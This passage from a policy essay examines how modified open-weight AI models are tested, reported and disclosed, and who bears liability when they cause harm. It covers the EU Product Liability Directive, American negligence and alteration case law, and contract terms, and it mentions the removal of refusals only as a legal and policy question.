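and a firm that does not test pays nothing. If the test costs $1,000 and reporting costs $50,000, a firm with a 2% chance of a bad result expects to pay $2,000, and a firm with a 20% chance expects to pay $11,000. The firms most likely to have made something dangerous would save the most by not looking. (This leaves out any benefit from knowing the answer, which for an honest firm may be large.)

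Test results are also noisy. Take a 100-question test on which the original model gets half the answers right, and suppose that fine-tuning has changed nothing. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. The unchanged model would appear to have gained at least ten points about 8% of the time. With around 200 new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models a day, that could mean 16 false alarms a day from one family. Using 400 questions would reduce this to about one every two days. Putting the same questions to both models should reduce the error further, so this problem is fairly easy to manage if modifiers use a decent test.

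Deciding what to make public is harder, because a notice that a downloadable model gives unusually good help with viruses would show attackers which model to download. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential, saying that they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response.

Complete secrecy would leave other modifiers building on the dangerous version. The authority and the hosting service could get the details first, so the service can remove the public copy. How much to disclose afterwards should depend on how far the model has spread. Quiet removal is probably best for a model with a dozen downloads, but if hundreds of people have built on it, they need a warning to stop using that version, even if they get no further details.

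### Making it easier to report

A government could reduce *R* by accepting a one-page confidential form, which would cost less than a formal submission, and by barring officials from using a prompt, honest report as grounds for a fine. This protection should not extend to a modifier that reports a danger and then publishes the model anyway. Otherwise, modifiers could avoid fines for publishing dangerous models by reporting them first.

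Employees who report dangers also need protection. California's new whistleblower rules cover frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee of the five-person firm would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. That law may not help if the firm had no legal duty to report the danger.

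Protection makes reporting less risky, but it does not make anyone run a test. A duty to report based on the training data or the project's purpose would apply even without a test. Before training, the firm could tell an authority or a hosting service which model it was modifying, what kind of data it was using and whether it planned to publish the weights. This would take less than an hour, and the recipient could offer a test or ask the firm to wait.

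A modifier can apply such a trigger in advance, which is also the main advantage of the EU's compute rule, and the trigger is more closely related to the danger than compute is. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which subjects to list as sensitive. Listing "biology" would produce far too many notices, while a narrow list of methods for working with dangerous viruses might miss the firm's protocols or give ideas to people who would misuse them. The trigger would also miss a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after training on recipes, or one that became better at hacking because its modifier had made it generally more reliable.

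In those cases, modifiers would still need a duty to report serious dangers they happen to find. The five-person firm would already have told someone before publishing the weights, while it could still change the model or keep it private.

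## Who pays for harm after a substantial modification

Suppose the five-person firm publishes its model after all. Another company builds it into a laboratory assistant, the assistant gives a technician a wrong instruction, and an explosion injures her. Testing and notification can no longer prevent the injury, but liability law decides whether she can claim compensation from the assistant's maker, the firm, the original developer, or none of them. The prospect of paying compensation also gives all three a reason to take care beforehand.

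### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), which corrected the original date of 9 December. Products released before then stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification may bring an earlier product under the new ones. Someone who substantially modifies a 2025 model in 2027 could therefore face stricter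 liability than the model's original developer.

Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most are behind schedule. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as complete. It lists Lithuania as in progress and does not mention Germany's law. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law for a while.

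The Directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information and "mere source code" are not products. A file of model weights doesn't clearly fit either category, though a court might well call it software because running it produces the harmful behaviour. The assistant's maker could argue that a wrong instruction is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product under the old rules, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

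Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face would normally be exempt. If a company then builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects. Supplying a model for free does not by itself exempt a business, because the Directive treats free supply as commercial when it has an economic character. The Directive may therefore cover a developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and it may also cover the five-person firm.

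People, but not companies, can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost personal data and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A hospital attacked with the help of a modified model would have to rely on other laws.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

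Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Product-safety law decides first whether a change is substantial. The EU's general product-safety regulation likewise treats a substantial modifier as the manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice* (2026). Where safety law sets no threshold, the Directive asks whether the change

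- alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and
- creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Both conditions must hold. Neither involves computing power, so a $42 fine-tune could qualify. The table applies the second condition to common modifications. Courts have not yet ruled on any of these modifications.

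| Modification | Does it change performance, purpose or type? | Does it change the risk? | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a model without changing its behaviour | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Turning a general model into a medical adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the original developer foresaw it |
| Removing refusals | Probably | Yes | Doubtful, because any competent developer foresees it |
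| Training on harmless text that happens to weaken refusals | Arguably | Yes | Arguable, and researchers have warned of it since 2023 |

Oddly, the foresight condition means that the more thoroughly an original developer's risk assessment predicts what others will do to its model, the less likely their changes are to count as substantial and make them manufacturers. The effect is limited, because the Directive's ordinary definition of a manufacturer also covers anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. A modifier that markets its version as its own product will therefore often be a manufacturer even if the original developer predicted the change.

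### Whether the original developer agreed to the change

Under the Directive, the original manufacturer keeps control of a product if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can still supply updates. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid interface, the original developer runs the training and serves the resulting model, so the change is almost certainly within the developer's control. If so, the developer cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after it first released the model.

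Open-weight models are harder to classify. Their licences usually expressly permit modification, which looks like consent. If a court agreed, the original developer could be liable for defects introduced by people it has never heard of. The European Parliament and Council say in a recital to the Directive that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. That helps the developer by analogy, but express permission is stronger evidence of consent than a failure to prohibit. The Directive doesn't settle whether such a licence counts as consent.

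If the original developer did not control the modification, it can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. The victim may reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were too easy to remove. She could also point out that the maker of a defective product remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. The developer would say that nobody is entitled to expect a model to keep refusing requests when anyone can retrain its weights.

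A modifier also has a defence if it can prove that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works for a refurbished washing machine with a faulty original motor, but it works badly for fine-tuning because, as Hopkins and colleagues argue, fine-tuning blends the original model with the later training. A modifier would find it easier to show that the original model gave the same wrong instruction, so it has good reason to keep a copy of that model and record its test results.

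Neither company can easily avoid liability by claiming ignorance. A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law does not allow even this defence. A firm therefore gains much less by skipping a safety test than it would under the Centre for the Governance of AI's proposal, where duties depend partly on what a modifier knew.

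### Several companies, one injury

The laboratory assistant's maker is liable if it built a defective model into its product. The maker of the defective component is also liable, unless the defect is due to the assistant's design or to instructions from the assistant's maker. The technician can claim the full amount from any liable company without first working out each company's share of the blame, and that company can then try to recover some of it from the others.

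The assistant's maker can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a supplier that is a small software firm, though the technician can still sue the supplier directly. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. Germany's government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

### Negligence and altered products in America

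American law has no single equivalent of the Directive, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A victim can also sue for negligence, by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. Omitting a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of an accident that it would prevent, and *L* the resulting loss. If a $10,000 test would remove a 0.05% chance of causing $50 million of harm, *P* × *L* is $25,000 and a careful firm would run the test.

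California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied a duty of reasonable care to derivative models. Howell objects to such duties, arguing that nobody would normally blame a carmaker if someone used its car to carry a bomb into a market. But a carmaker can do little about bombers without making the car useless, whereas a model's developer can at least measure what the model does with its refusals removed before deciding to publish it.

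A manufacturer often has a defence if someone altered its product after sale. In a 1980 New York case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because a substantial alteration had caused the injury. Removing a model's refusals is fairly similar to altering the safety gate. In 1998 the same court limited the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart*, which concerned a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. It held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of removing the guard. Courts in some other states also ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration. An original developer would therefore be wise to warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

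The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems. As introduced, it would make a company that deploys someone else's system liable as a developer if the company substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. This resembles the European approach, but the bill is aimed at deployers, so it less clearly covers a modifier that only publishes weights.

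Colorado's 2024 AI law uses a narrower test. It treats anyone who makes an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system as a developer. The change must be deliberate and create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool unlawfully disfavouring one group. Making a model more useful for building weapons would not count. The law also left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so victims could not sue under it. Colorado's legislature has since postponed the law and reconsidered its contents, so the definition is more useful as a drafting example than as a statement of current Colorado law.

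### What contracts can shift

Companies can use contracts to shift the cost of harm between themselves, but under the Directive they cannot use one to limit what they owe an injured person. A disclaimer denies responsibility for losses, while an indemnity goes further and commits one party to covering claims made against the other.

JPMorgan's terms leave clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Directive would not override those terms, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

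Meta's licence for Llama 3 provides the model without warranties, limits Meta's liability and requires anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta against related claims by others. If the five-person firm had used Llama 3 and the technician sued Meta successfully, Meta could try to recover the money from the firm. But it could recover only what the firm can pay, and the technician never agreed to the indemnity. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims liability but has no such general indemnity.

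### The case for relying on liability

Legislators do not have to predict which modifications will be dangerous if courts can look at what happened. This is useful for fine-tuning, which can have side effects that neither a compute threshold nor a list of sensitive topics would catch.

Williams and colleagues note that relying on liability also keeps regulation narrow. The many thousands of modifiers whose models harm nobody would not have to file reports or register with an authority.

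The threat of a claim can still change what companies do before any harm occurs. A company that will be liable for a supplier's model in its assistant has good reason to ask for the model's test results. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance and to make sure their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. An insurer might refuse to cover an untested biology model, which would put pressure on the firm to test it without any new safety law.

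### Proof, money and time

The technician knows which assistant she was using, but someone harmed by a deepfake or a cyberattack may never learn which model produced it, let alone who fine-tuned that model. The Directive helps only once a victim has found a defendant. A court can then order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive".

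Germany goes further by letting courts order disclosure from companies that are not being sued. Someone harmed by a modified model could therefore seek the original developer's records, though the developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets. Italy has had its own AI rules in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, they include disclosure of evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue a liability insurer directly.

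Small modifiers may also be unable to pay. In the earlier example, a $10,000 test prevented $25,000 of expected harm. If the firm has only $500,000 and no insurance, it can lose no more than that, so the test saves it only

0.0005 × $500,000 = $250.

A firm that thought only about money would skip the test. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk. The Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. In a non-binding request, Germany's parliament has asked its government to consider both a privately funded scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

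Courts will take years to answer the questions that the Directive leaves open. Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and appeals will add to the delay. Britain is further behind. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products but expects to finish its report only in late 2027. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

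A delay of several years in deciding who pays is tolerable when the harm is an injured hand and an insurer can cover it. If a modified model helped someone release a virus that killed people, the damages could exceed the assets of every company involved, and a court judgment would not reverse the deaths.
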